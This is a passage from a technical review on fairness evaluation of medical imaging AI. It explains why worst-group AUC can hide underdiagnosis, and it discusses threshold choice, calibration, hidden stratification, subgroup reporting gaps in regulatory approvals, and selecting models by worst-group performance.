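A model can have the same AUC in two patient groups while missing far more disease in one of them. This can happen when one group's scores are lower overall, which leaves its AUC unchanged but puts fewer of its patients above a shared threshold.

### A shift in scores

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 in both group A and group B. As in the earlier examples, the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with centres 1.81 apart. Both curves lie half a standard deviation lower in group B than in group A.

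A hospital picks a single threshold for both groups that gives 80% sensitivity in group A. This threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of group A's diseased curve and 0.97 above the centre of its healthy curve, so the FPR is 17%. In group B, the same threshold is only 0.34 below the diseased centre and 1.47 above the healthy one, so sensitivity is 63% and the FPR is 7%. If each group has 100 people with the disease, the model misses 20 in group A and 37 in group B.

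The worst group by AUC may also be a different group from the one with the most missed diagnoses. Suppose group C has an AUC of 0.85, and its healthy scores are centred 0.4 higher than those of group A:

| Group | AUC | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 80% | 17% |
| B | 0.90 | 63% | 7% |
| C | 0.85 | 81% | 28% |

Worst-group AUC would draw attention to group C, which has the most false alarms. But a sick patient in group B is about twice as likely to be missed as one in group C.

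Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40. Their chest X-ray models had a median sensitivity of 70% and a median FPR of 28% for White patients, compared with 50% and 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures are consistent with an AUC of about 0.78 in both groups, with scores half a standard deviation lower for Hispanic or Latino patients. This is only suggestive, because the figures are medians over many models and the racial differences in sensitivity were not significant across all ages.

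### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, compared missed diagnoses between patient groups. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and then on all three together (707,626 images from 129,819 patients).

They focused on the label "no finding". A positive prediction for this label means "healthy", so a false positive is a missed diagnosis. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of X-rays with some disease that the model labels "no finding". They used the same threshold for all groups.

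On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, for example, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert. On ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but that test set had only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80.

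Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues show the rates in charts rather than as numbers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* gives numbers for a newer kind of model, which learns from images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

In general, the model also called fewer healthy patients ill in the groups where it missed more diagnoses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model was selectively calling patients in these groups healthy, rather than simply making more random errors. That seems right, but group B in the first example has the same pattern. The pattern shows that a group's scores lean towards "healthy" but doesn't explain why.

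### The objection about prevalence and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that these results cannot show whether the models are biased. Their first reason is that the groups differ in age and in how much disease they have. Zhang and colleagues give the share of MIMIC-CXR images labelled "no finding" in each group:

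| Group | "No finding" |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–40 | 63% |
| Over 80 | 23% |
| Black | 44% |
| White | 35% |
| Women | 43% |
| Men | 37% |

The groups with high underdiagnosis rates are thus largely those with the most healthy X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to produce different error rates in such data even if each disease looks the same in every group. Developers could correct these differences by resampling the data, reweighting the training or adjusting the thresholds.

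Bernhardt and colleagues' second reason is that the labels may be wrong more often in some groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors miss 60 of them and record them as healthy. A model that copies the doctors would match every label but miss 20% of the sick patients. A model that finds all 300 would appear to raise 60 false alarms. Because the training and test labels came from the same records, testing could make a biased model look fair, or the reverse. Changing the threshold can't fix this, and they think relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy.

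The labels are also noisy in general. A program extracted them from radiologists' reports. When researchers compared some of the CheXpert labels with radiologists' annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues addressed part of this in their original article. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a group is at a disadvantage if a model misses its illnesses more often, whatever the reason. They also acknowledged that the labels may contain doctors' biases and warned that a model could amplify those biases.

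The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the labels are roughly right, the higher rate of missed diagnoses harms patients whatever its cause. But Bernhardt and colleagues are right that the remedy depends on the cause, which the 2021 results do not identify.

### Testing the explanation

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how far differences in age and prevalence could explain the gap. They trained DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set a threshold for each label that gave an FPR of 20% over all patients. The ROC curves for White, Asian and Black patients were similar, but at these thresholds the groups were at different points on the curves.

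They then drew new test sets from the original ones, with equal numbers from each race and with similar ages and disease prevalence. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"No finding"** | | | |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Patients with a finding called healthy | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Same, after resampling | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| **Pleural effusion** | | | |
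| AUC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Effusions missed | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Same, after resampling | 15% | 18% | 20% |

For "no finding", resampling removed most of the gap, and all of it on CheXpert, where the rate had been 23% for Black patients and 20% for the other two groups. Sensitivity and FPR don't depend directly on prevalence, so the change probably reflects age and the mix of diseases among the patients with a finding.

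For pleural effusion, the gap remained after resampling. On CheXpert, the model missed 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in White patients before resampling, and 28% and 22% after. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. That fits CheXpert, where Black patients also had the lowest AUC after resampling (0.85, compared with 0.87 for White patients). On MIMIC-CXR, however, Black patients had the highest AUC and the highest rate of missed effusions, so the problem there was where the threshold fell.

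Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other dataset. The gaps stayed about the same, which they take as a sign that the make-up of the test sets, rather than bias in the models, caused the gaps. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, since both models were trained on US hospital records and could share a bias. They acknowledge that neither experiment can detect or correct label errors.

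### Rare findings

If the threshold causes many of the missed diagnoses, moving it should prevent them. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested this for rare chest X-ray findings. They measured the miss rate, which is 1 minus sensitivity, in the sex that had the higher rate, using two datasets:

| Method | Worst miss rate by sex, VinDr-CXR | Worst miss rate by sex, MIMIC-CXR |
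|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.705 | 0.908 |
| Asymmetric loss | 0.557 | 0.928 |
| Asymmetric loss with group weights | 0.507 | 0.912 |
| Same model, new thresholds | 0.157 | 0.795 |

Asymmetric loss is a training method that treats errors on positive and negative cases differently, which helps when positives are rare. The group weights give extra importance to rare findings in groups with few examples of them. For the last row, Pham and colleagues kept the model and its scores but changed the thresholds for the rare findings. Each finding still had one threshold for all patients. Among thresholds where at least 5% of positive calls were correct, they chose the one with the highest sensitivity in the worst group.

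On VinDr-CXR, the miss rate fell by 0.548. The asymmetric loss accounted for 0.148 of this, the group weights for 0.050 and the thresholds for 0.350. Changing the thresholds could not have affected any AUC, because the scores stayed the same.

The new thresholds also produced many more false alarms. Positive calls for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays, although the test set had only about 3.7 rare findings per 100. Based on the published counts, the average FPR for a rare finding rose from about 0.7% to about 7%, and each additional finding detected came with about 17 additional false positives. Requiring 10% of positive calls to be correct, instead of 5%, cut the calls to 18.2 per 100 and raised the average miss rate over all patients from 0.269 to 0.313, which looks like a much better tradeoff.

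The VinDr-CXR figures are imprecise because the test set had just 56 rare findings in 1,500 images, and only 49% of the images had a usable record of the patient's sex. The 95% confidence interval for the final miss rate is wide (0.03 to 0.38), but it doesn't overlap the interval for standard training (0.53 to 0.90).

The MIMIC-CXR test is much larger, with 2,889 rare findings, and its results are less encouraging. The loss and the weights did not help, and even with the new thresholds the model missed about 80% of rare findings in the worse-served sex. When a model ranks rare findings poorly, lowering the thresholds can't catch most of them without causing a very large number of false alarms.

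### Calibration by age and skin type

A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates of disease, so that about 20% of patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. Checking calibration in each group helps show whether a shift in scores is a fault.

The lower scores in group B could be correct. Suppose 20% of group A and 9% of group B have the disease, and a model that takes group into account gives each person their true probability of disease. The log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the number of sick people per healthy person) then differ by 0.91 between the groups. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.81 on the log-odds scale, so group B's scores are 0.91/1.81, or half a standard deviation, lower, the same shift as in the first example. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore miss 37% of cases in group B and 20% in group A. If the disease were equally common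 in both groups, the same shift would mean that the model underestimated the risk in group B or overestimated it in group A.

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of the model that won a 2020 melanoma detection competition, using 10,982 images from the competition and 603 from a New York cancer centre. They trained further models to predict where its probabilities were wrong, rather than checking a fixed list of groups. They then shuffled the values of one attribute at a time, such as age or sex, to see how much each one mattered.

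The winning model was miscalibrated for at least one group in each dataset, and age was the most important patient attribute in both. On the competition images, the model overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it. But Dominique and colleagues allowed no margin of error, so even slight miscalibration could have counted, and their result doesn't show that the problem is large.

The study provides almost no evidence about darker skin. The New York images included 22 of skin type IV and none of types V or VI, so Dominique and colleagues compared only types I and II and found no significant differences in AUC.

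The New York images also show how misleading similar AUCs can be. At a threshold meant to detect 95% of melanomas, the winning model had these results:

| Age | AUC | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.853 | 94% | 46% |
| 65 and over | 0.833 | 97% | 76% |

Older patients without melanoma were much more likely to get a false alarm than younger ones, although the AUCs for the two groups differed by only 0.02. Melanoma was about twice as common among the older patients (21% compared with 10%), so even a calibrated model would have produced part of the difference in false alarms.

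### Separate thresholds for each group

The obvious remedy for a shift in scores is a separate threshold for each group. Lowering group B's threshold by half a standard deviation gives it 80% sensitivity and a 17% FPR, the same as group A. Unlike a training penalty on unequal error rates, this requires no retraining.

It works this well only because the two groups have the same ROC curve. At 80% sensitivity, group C has an FPR of 27%, and no threshold can give it the same sensitivity and FPR as group A. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that where the curves don't meet at the desired rates, equalising both rates requires deliberately adding random errors for some groups. This is a form of levelling down. A developer can always equalise missed diagnoses alone, but the false alarms may then become very unequal.

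They also raise practical problems. The hospital has to know each patient's group, which can be uncertain for race. The number of thresholds grows quickly, because two sexes, four age bands, four races and three types of insurance make 96 combinations. Many of these would have too few patients to set a threshold reliably. With 30 diseased images, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

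A more basic objection to lowering group B's threshold is that it can treat patients with the same risk differently. If the scores in the first example are calibrated probabilities, with 20% of group A and 9% of group B ill, the shared threshold corresponds to a 22% chance of disease and group B's new threshold to about 10%. A patient in group B with a 15% risk would get a follow-up scan, while a patient in group A with the same risk would not. That is hard to justify if the scan has the same benefits and harms for both. But if group B's scores understate its risk, correcting them or lowering its threshold would treat people with equal risk more equally.

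Separate thresholds therefore seem reasonable when a group's scores are miscalibrated and there are enough reliable labels to show it. They are a poor way to compensate for a real difference in prevalence. If doctors underdiagnosed the group, the labels can't distinguish miscalibration from a real difference in prevalence.

Using different thresholds for different races or sexes also faces a legal obstacle, because it explicitly treats patients differently, which many countries restrict. In the United States, for example, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex or age in health programmes that receive federal money. A hospital could argue that separate thresholds correct unequal treatment rather than cause it, but it would need legal advice before relying on that argument. Glocker and colleagues note that making a model fair may sometimes require using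 group membership, and that ethical limits and regulation must also be considered.

Basing the threshold on how the image was taken may avoid some of these problems. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. For this method, the hospital needs to know the view but not the patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any threshold method, and they recommend checking whether group thresholds remove the gaps without harming anyone.

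### What to report beside worst-group AUC

Three further measures would reveal the problems described here. At the shared threshold, worst-group sensitivity is the lowest sensitivity in any group, and worst-group FPR is the highest FPR. The third measure is the largest calibration error in any group. A simple way to measure calibration error is to compare the average predicted probability in each group with the share of its patients who have the disease. If a model predicts an average risk of 12% in a group where 20% are ill, its scores there are too low.

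Each measure should come with the name of the group, because the worst group can differ. For pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues' results by race would look like this:

| Measure | Value | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group AUC | 0.89 | White |
| Worst-group sensitivity | 0.79 | Black |
| Worst-group FPR | 0.22 | White |

A reader who saw only the first row would not learn that the model missed the most effusions in Black patients.

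The evaluator should use the threshold the clinic will use, and fix it before seeing the test results. A threshold that maximises the F1 score is convenient for research, but it doesn't reflect how a hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms. If no clinical threshold exists yet, the evaluator can report sensitivity and FPR at several plausible ones. These measures, like worst-group AUC, should be reported with confidence intervals and group sizes.

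## Weak groups that evaluations do not measure

Worst-group AUC cannot reveal a weakness in a group that the evaluation leaves out. A group can be left out because nobody labelled it, because the evaluator looked at sex, age and skin type only one at a time, or because the researchers never published results for it.

Missing labels lead to hidden stratification, where a labelled class contains unlabelled kinds of case on which the model performs differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some near its edge. If a dataset gives them all one label, an evaluator can't check whether the model misses one kind.

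### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The best-known case involves pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain:

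| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive calls that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set were already being treated with a drain, so those patients were at much less risk. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the patients without a drain most needed a correct diagnosis, but the model was much worse at detecting their pneumothoraces. An evaluator who compared only men with women, or old with young, would probably not have noticed this difference.

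The gap doesn't prove that the model was using the drains, because patients with and without a drain may also differ in how much of the lung has collapsed. The low AUC still matters for the untreated patients, whatever its cause.

Subtypes of a disease differ from groups such as men and women in one useful way. They have no healthy patients of their own, so an evaluator can compare every subtype with the same healthy images. If subtype $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the diseased images, the overall AUC is then a plain weighted average:

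$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{AUC}_k.$$

For the collapsed lungs, this would give 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. The published figures therefore probably come from different healthy images or different labels, but the article doesn't explain this.

### Subtle hip fractures

Hidden stratification can occur even when the overall AUC is almost perfect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance:

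| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The model missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of all fractures. Sensitivity was significantly lower for both cervical and subtle fractures than overall. The data included only 38 subtle fractures, so the true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

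Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't give an AUC for the subtle fractures, but it could have been low without reducing the overall AUC much, because these were only 5.9% of all fractures. If the AUC for subtle fractures had been 0.90, and the model had ranked every other fracture above every healthy hip, the weighted average would still have been 0.994.

A model can also perform poorly on a common subtype. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a third model to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands in the MURA dataset. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three subtypes they labelled, but its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. They think this weakness is unlikely to matter much, because degenerative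 disease is rarely urgent.

### Looking for subtypes by hand and by computer

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to search for hidden subtypes. In schema completion, specialists decide before the test which subtypes matter, then label them in the test images. The researchers found the weakness on hip fractures this way. The method requires no new labels for the much larger training set, and a professional body could set a standard list. But specialists can omit an important subtype, and new treatments can make a list out of date.

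In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. An auditor can find a problem that nobody expected, but only if they recognise the pattern, and a rare subtype may produce too few errors for a pattern to be visible.

The third method, algorithmic measurement, uses software to sort the images into clusters and compares the model's error rates between them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, a simple clustering method, to the numbers the network calculates just before its final score. They sorted the diseased images into two to five clusters and picked one with many errors and one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person looking at the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing this difference.

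The same clustering method failed on MURA. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so the clusters did little to identify it as the weak subtype. Clustering works only if the network's internal representations differ between subtypes.

### Newer automatic searches

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called DOMINO. A separate network, CLIP, converts each image into a list of numbers. The adapted method then sorts the images into 15 groups whose members have similar numbers and get similar predictions from the model under test. It forms the groups without diagnoses or patient records, although the evaluator still needs diagnoses to measure accuracy in each one.

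Bissoto and colleagues first tested the method on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training images, both marks were more common on X-rays with the disease, so the model could learn to rely on them. Comparing images with and without the lines did not reveal a much larger gap caused by the tag. DOMINO's automatic groups revealed that gap without any record of either mark.

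Bissoto and colleagues then applied DOMINO to 22,281 ordinary chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most of the groups DOMINO found, but below 60% in some. Grouping the images by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak. The comparison somewhat favours DOMINO, because for the recorded attributes they averaged each image's group accuracies over all the attributes, which narrows the range. The weak groups didn't correspond to any sex, age band or ethnicity, so a demographic audit would have been unlikely to find them.

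On skin photographs, DOMINO found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the model's accuracy was 5%. Only about 37 predictions were correct, so the model must have classified at least 684 benign lesions as malignant, and its errors were mostly false alarms rather than missed cancers. The 5% figure also makes the problem look worse than it is, because DOMINO forms groups partly from the model's predictions. It tends to group images that the model classifies as malignant, and most of the images in such a group will be false alarms because malignant lesions are rare in this dataset.

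Using the model's scores to form groups is a particular problem for AUC. If all the images in a group have similar scores, the model is unlikely to rank them correctly, and the group's AUC will be low even if the model works well on those patients. An evaluator measuring worst-group AUC should form the groups without using the model's scores.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays into clusters by how much of each image is fine detail and noise and how much is broad shading. This balance can vary with the scanner and the processing. They then calculated a model's AUC in each cluster for three findings, including pleural effusion.

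To control for chance, they also sorted the images at random into clusters with the same sizes and the same share of diseased images. The AUCs varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, sometimes almost twice as much. This is good evidence of a real effect, but it also means chance accounts for a substantial part of the variation.

Halimi and colleagues also combined the X-rays that fitted no large cluster into one group of outliers. This group's AUC for pleural effusion was well below the other groups' in two US datasets but above them in a Spanish one. Neither the appearance of the images nor the patients' demographics readily explained the differences, so a hospital could know that a model does badly on a cluster but not which patients to watch.

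*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPRA, a method that produces groups people can name. It predicts attributes such as age band, image quality or lesion location from the image itself, then corrects these predictions using a small set of images whose real attributes are known. In BRSET, a dataset of retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups matched the recorded attribute most closely linked to errors for 83% of images, compared with 38% for clusters based on the images alone.

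The groups gave a much less reliable picture of how large the gaps were. Li and colleagues' results include the performance gap, in percentage points, between groups based on recorded attributes and between CAPRA's groups:

| Dataset | Recorded groups | CAPRA's groups |
|---|---|---|
| BRSET (retinal photographs) | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 6.3 | 22.5 |

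CAPRA overestimated the gap by a factor of about four in two datasets and underestimated it by a factor of three in the other, so the gap between predicted groups is a poor estimate of the gap between the real groups.

The groups may still help in training. When Li and colleagues supplied them to five training methods on the three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It fell on CheXpert, from 77.7% to 74.5%, with DFR, a method that retrains only the last layer of a network. But CAPRA uses only attributes that someone chose in advance, so it would have found the chest-drain problem only if those attributes had included drains.

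Any automatic search compares many groups, so some will look weak by chance. To check whether a cluster is really weak, someone has to work out what its images have in common, label that feature in new patients and recalculate the AUC.

### Combinations of sex, age and skin type

Even complete labels can fail to reveal a weak group if the evaluator uses only one attribute at a time. Suppose a model has the following sensitivities, and each of the four combinations has the same number of diseased patients:

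| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Women | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Both sexes | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model can miss four times as many cases among younger women and older men as among other patients, yet show no difference when an evaluator compares men with women and then younger with older patients. Real data can also show larger problems in combined groups. In Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' chest X-ray study, rates of missed disease were often higher for patients in two affected groups than for those in one.

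When an evaluation tests every combination of attributes, the groups quickly become too small to test reliably. Two sexes, three age bands and three skin-type bands make 18 combinations, or 47 groups if single attributes and pairs are also included.

Suppose a test set has 6,000 skin photographs, half of them of women, 20% of people under 40 and 8% of skin types V–VI. Suppose also that these attributes are unrelated and that 10% of the images in every group are malignant:

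| Group | Images | Malignant | Standard error of an AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,000 | 600 | 0.01 |
| Women | 3,000 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Women under 40 | 600 | 60 | 0.03 |
| Women under 40 with skin types V–VI | 48 | 5 | 0.11 |

For the last group, a measured AUC of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value as low as 0.63. Getting 30 malignant images in that group would take a test set of about 37,500 images. Real datasets would usually need to be even larger, because skin cancer is less common in young people.

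### What statistics can recover

Cross-group AUCs can still provide some information about small combined groups. The smallest group, young women with dark skin, has 43 benign images and five malignant ones. If the AUC comparing its benign images with all 600 malignant images in the test set is about 0.85, the standard error is only 0.02, which is small enough to show whether the model tends to raise false alarms for this group. Comparing the group's five malignant images with all 5,400 benign images hardly helps, because the result still depends on only five malignant scores.

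Another option is partial pooling, which combines a group's own result with a prediction based on larger groups. The prediction might assume that the effects of sex, age and skin type simply add up. The estimate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_g = w\,\mathrm{AUC}_g + (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUC}_g^{\text{pred}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}_g^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the amount by which true AUCs typically differ from the predictions. An evaluator can estimate $\tau$ from the spread over all 18 combinations, after subtracting the part that chance would produce.

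Suppose the measured AUC for the smallest group is 0.60, the prediction is 0.80, $\tau$ is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.11. The weight on the group's own result is then 0.12, and the estimate is 0.12 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.78. This prevents a false alarm if the low result was due to chance, but it hides the failure if the model really fails for this combination. In the sensitivity example above, adding up the effects of sex and age would predict 75% for all four groups, so with little data, partial pooling would hide the pattern that the evaluator was looking for.

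Partial pooling is therefore useful for deciding where to collect more images, but it can't show that a model is safe for a group with five cancers, which would require more patients. Crossing many attributes left too few cases, so Li and colleagues had CAPRA consider one attribute at a time. As a result, CAPRA can also miss weaknesses that appear only in combinations of attributes.

### How often studies report results by group

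Often the researchers have large enough groups and know who belongs to them, but publish only overall results. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. They counted how many studies gave the number of patients in each group and how many gave the product's performance in each group:

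| Attribute | Group sizes | Performance by group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 392 | 83 | 77 |

Only 14% of the studies gave both for any attribute. Most studies had counts of the men and women tested, so missing data on sex can't explain the missing results in those studies. Recent studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report performance by group, and funding from the manufacturer made no clear difference either. These figures cover any measure of performance, so even fewer studies would let a reader calculate a worst-group AUC.

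These counts don't show that the products work badly for anyone. They show how little a reader can rule out. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with the lowest sensitivity that a group could have, given the overall figure $S$ and the group's share $x$ of the patients:

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}.$$

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray product, had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women were 47% of the patients on average. If every missed case had been a woman, sensitivity for women would have been 66%. If a group makes up 14% of the patients, its sensitivity could be zero even when overall sensitivity is 86%. Strictly, these calculations should use the group's share of patients with the disease, which can differ from its share of all patients. These are worst cases, and we can't tell from these figures how likely they are.

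Publishing more subgroup results would not be enough if the groups are small. Walston and colleagues estimate that a tuberculosis study needs 139 men and 139 women with the disease to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, that means testing about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. They judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets too small. Even in a study that met this target, the difference in sensitivity between men and women would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

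Documents from regulators have similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* covers 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report patients' age. For 12 Alzheimer's devices, researchers found no information about the training or test data in FDA summaries or journal articles, according to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*.

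Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Most of the studies were observational, and many had small groups of similar patients and limited subgroup analysis.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the products it examined that were approved in Japan came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by scanner manufacturer, which shows that companies can publish this kind of comparison. One lung nodule detector, for example, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

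Some groups have very little data available for testing. A review of 203 public imaging datasets found that children were barely represented, according to AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*. A developer who relies on those datasets will struggle to test a model on children.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for articles about clinical prediction models, should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. The checklist doesn't require worst-group AUC or any other particular fairness metric. Journals can ask authors to follow it, but it has no legal force. STARD-AI is a separate guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *New STARD-AI Guideline Sets Global Standard for Reporting AI Diagnostic Studies* (GMJ News, 2026) presents it as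 a response to inconsistent reporting.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending, but not legally requiring, that developers of AI devices evaluate performance in demographic subgroups. Walston and colleagues point out that neither FDA approval nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients. Companies also don't have to publish their submitted evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

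Walston and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the make-up of their test groups even when they expect no difference between them. If a hospital's records lack an attribute, its researchers could also test the product on a benchmark dataset that includes it. The results would not show how the product performs on the hospital's own patients, but they could reveal a weakness that can't be found in the local data.

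### The fairness metrics in use

The guidelines are vague partly because researchers don't agree on what to measure. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, found 62 fairness metrics in 41 publications. (The version that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026 counts 63 metrics in 42 publications.) Only 18 of the 62 were designed for healthcare, and 33 depend on a decision threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason. Most come without confidence intervals. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures whether the model leads to better clinical decisions.

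Matos and colleagues recommend comparing subgroup AUCs, as long as researchers also compare calibration. They advise against equity-scaled AUC and cross-group AUC for now, because too few studies have tested how these measures behave in medicine. This advice seems too strict for cross-group AUC, which has a simple meaning and can reveal a shift in scores that subgroup AUCs miss. Their objection to equity-scaled AUC is more convincing, because that measure is defined inconsistently.

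Worst-group AUC is not among the 11 ranking metrics the review identified. The closest is worst-group sensitivity, which the review recommends using with caution because one small group with a poor result can determine the value. The same is true of worst-group AUC. But the review also argues that fairness should mean acceptable performance for every group rather than equal performance no matter what else is lost. A drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have very different consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60, although the gap is the same. This supports reporting the lowest subgroup AUC, as long as the groups are large enough to measure it.

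## Choosing and training models by worst-group AUC

Developers can use worst-group AUC to build a model as well as to test it. The simplest way is to train as usual and keep the candidate model with the highest worst-group AUC. A more ambitious way is to change the training to give more weight to groups on which the model performs poorly. So far, neither method has reliably produced large gains.

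### Three ways to pick a model

Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's weights change at each step. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so developers usually run a sweep, training the same kind of model many times with different settings and comparing the results on validation images, which they keep out of both training and the final test. For MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues did 20 runs for each combination of method, dataset and patient attribute.

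Suppose a sweep produces four candidates:

| Candidate | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | Pooled AUC | Distance to ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.058 |

A developer who wants the best pooled AUC picks candidate 1.

A developer who follows the minimax Pareto rule first discards any candidate if another has a higher AUC for at least one group and a lower AUC for none. Candidate 2 has a higher AUC than candidate 4 for both groups, so the developer discards candidate 4. The other three form the Pareto front, and the developer picks the one with the highest worst-group AUC, candidate 3. Discarding candidates affects the choice only when candidates tie for the highest worst-group AUC, because a discarded candidate never has a higher worst-group AUC than the one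 that beat it.

The third rule uses an ideal point, made up of the best AUC that any candidate reached in each group. Here it is 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B. No candidate reaches both, so the developer picks the one with the smallest distance

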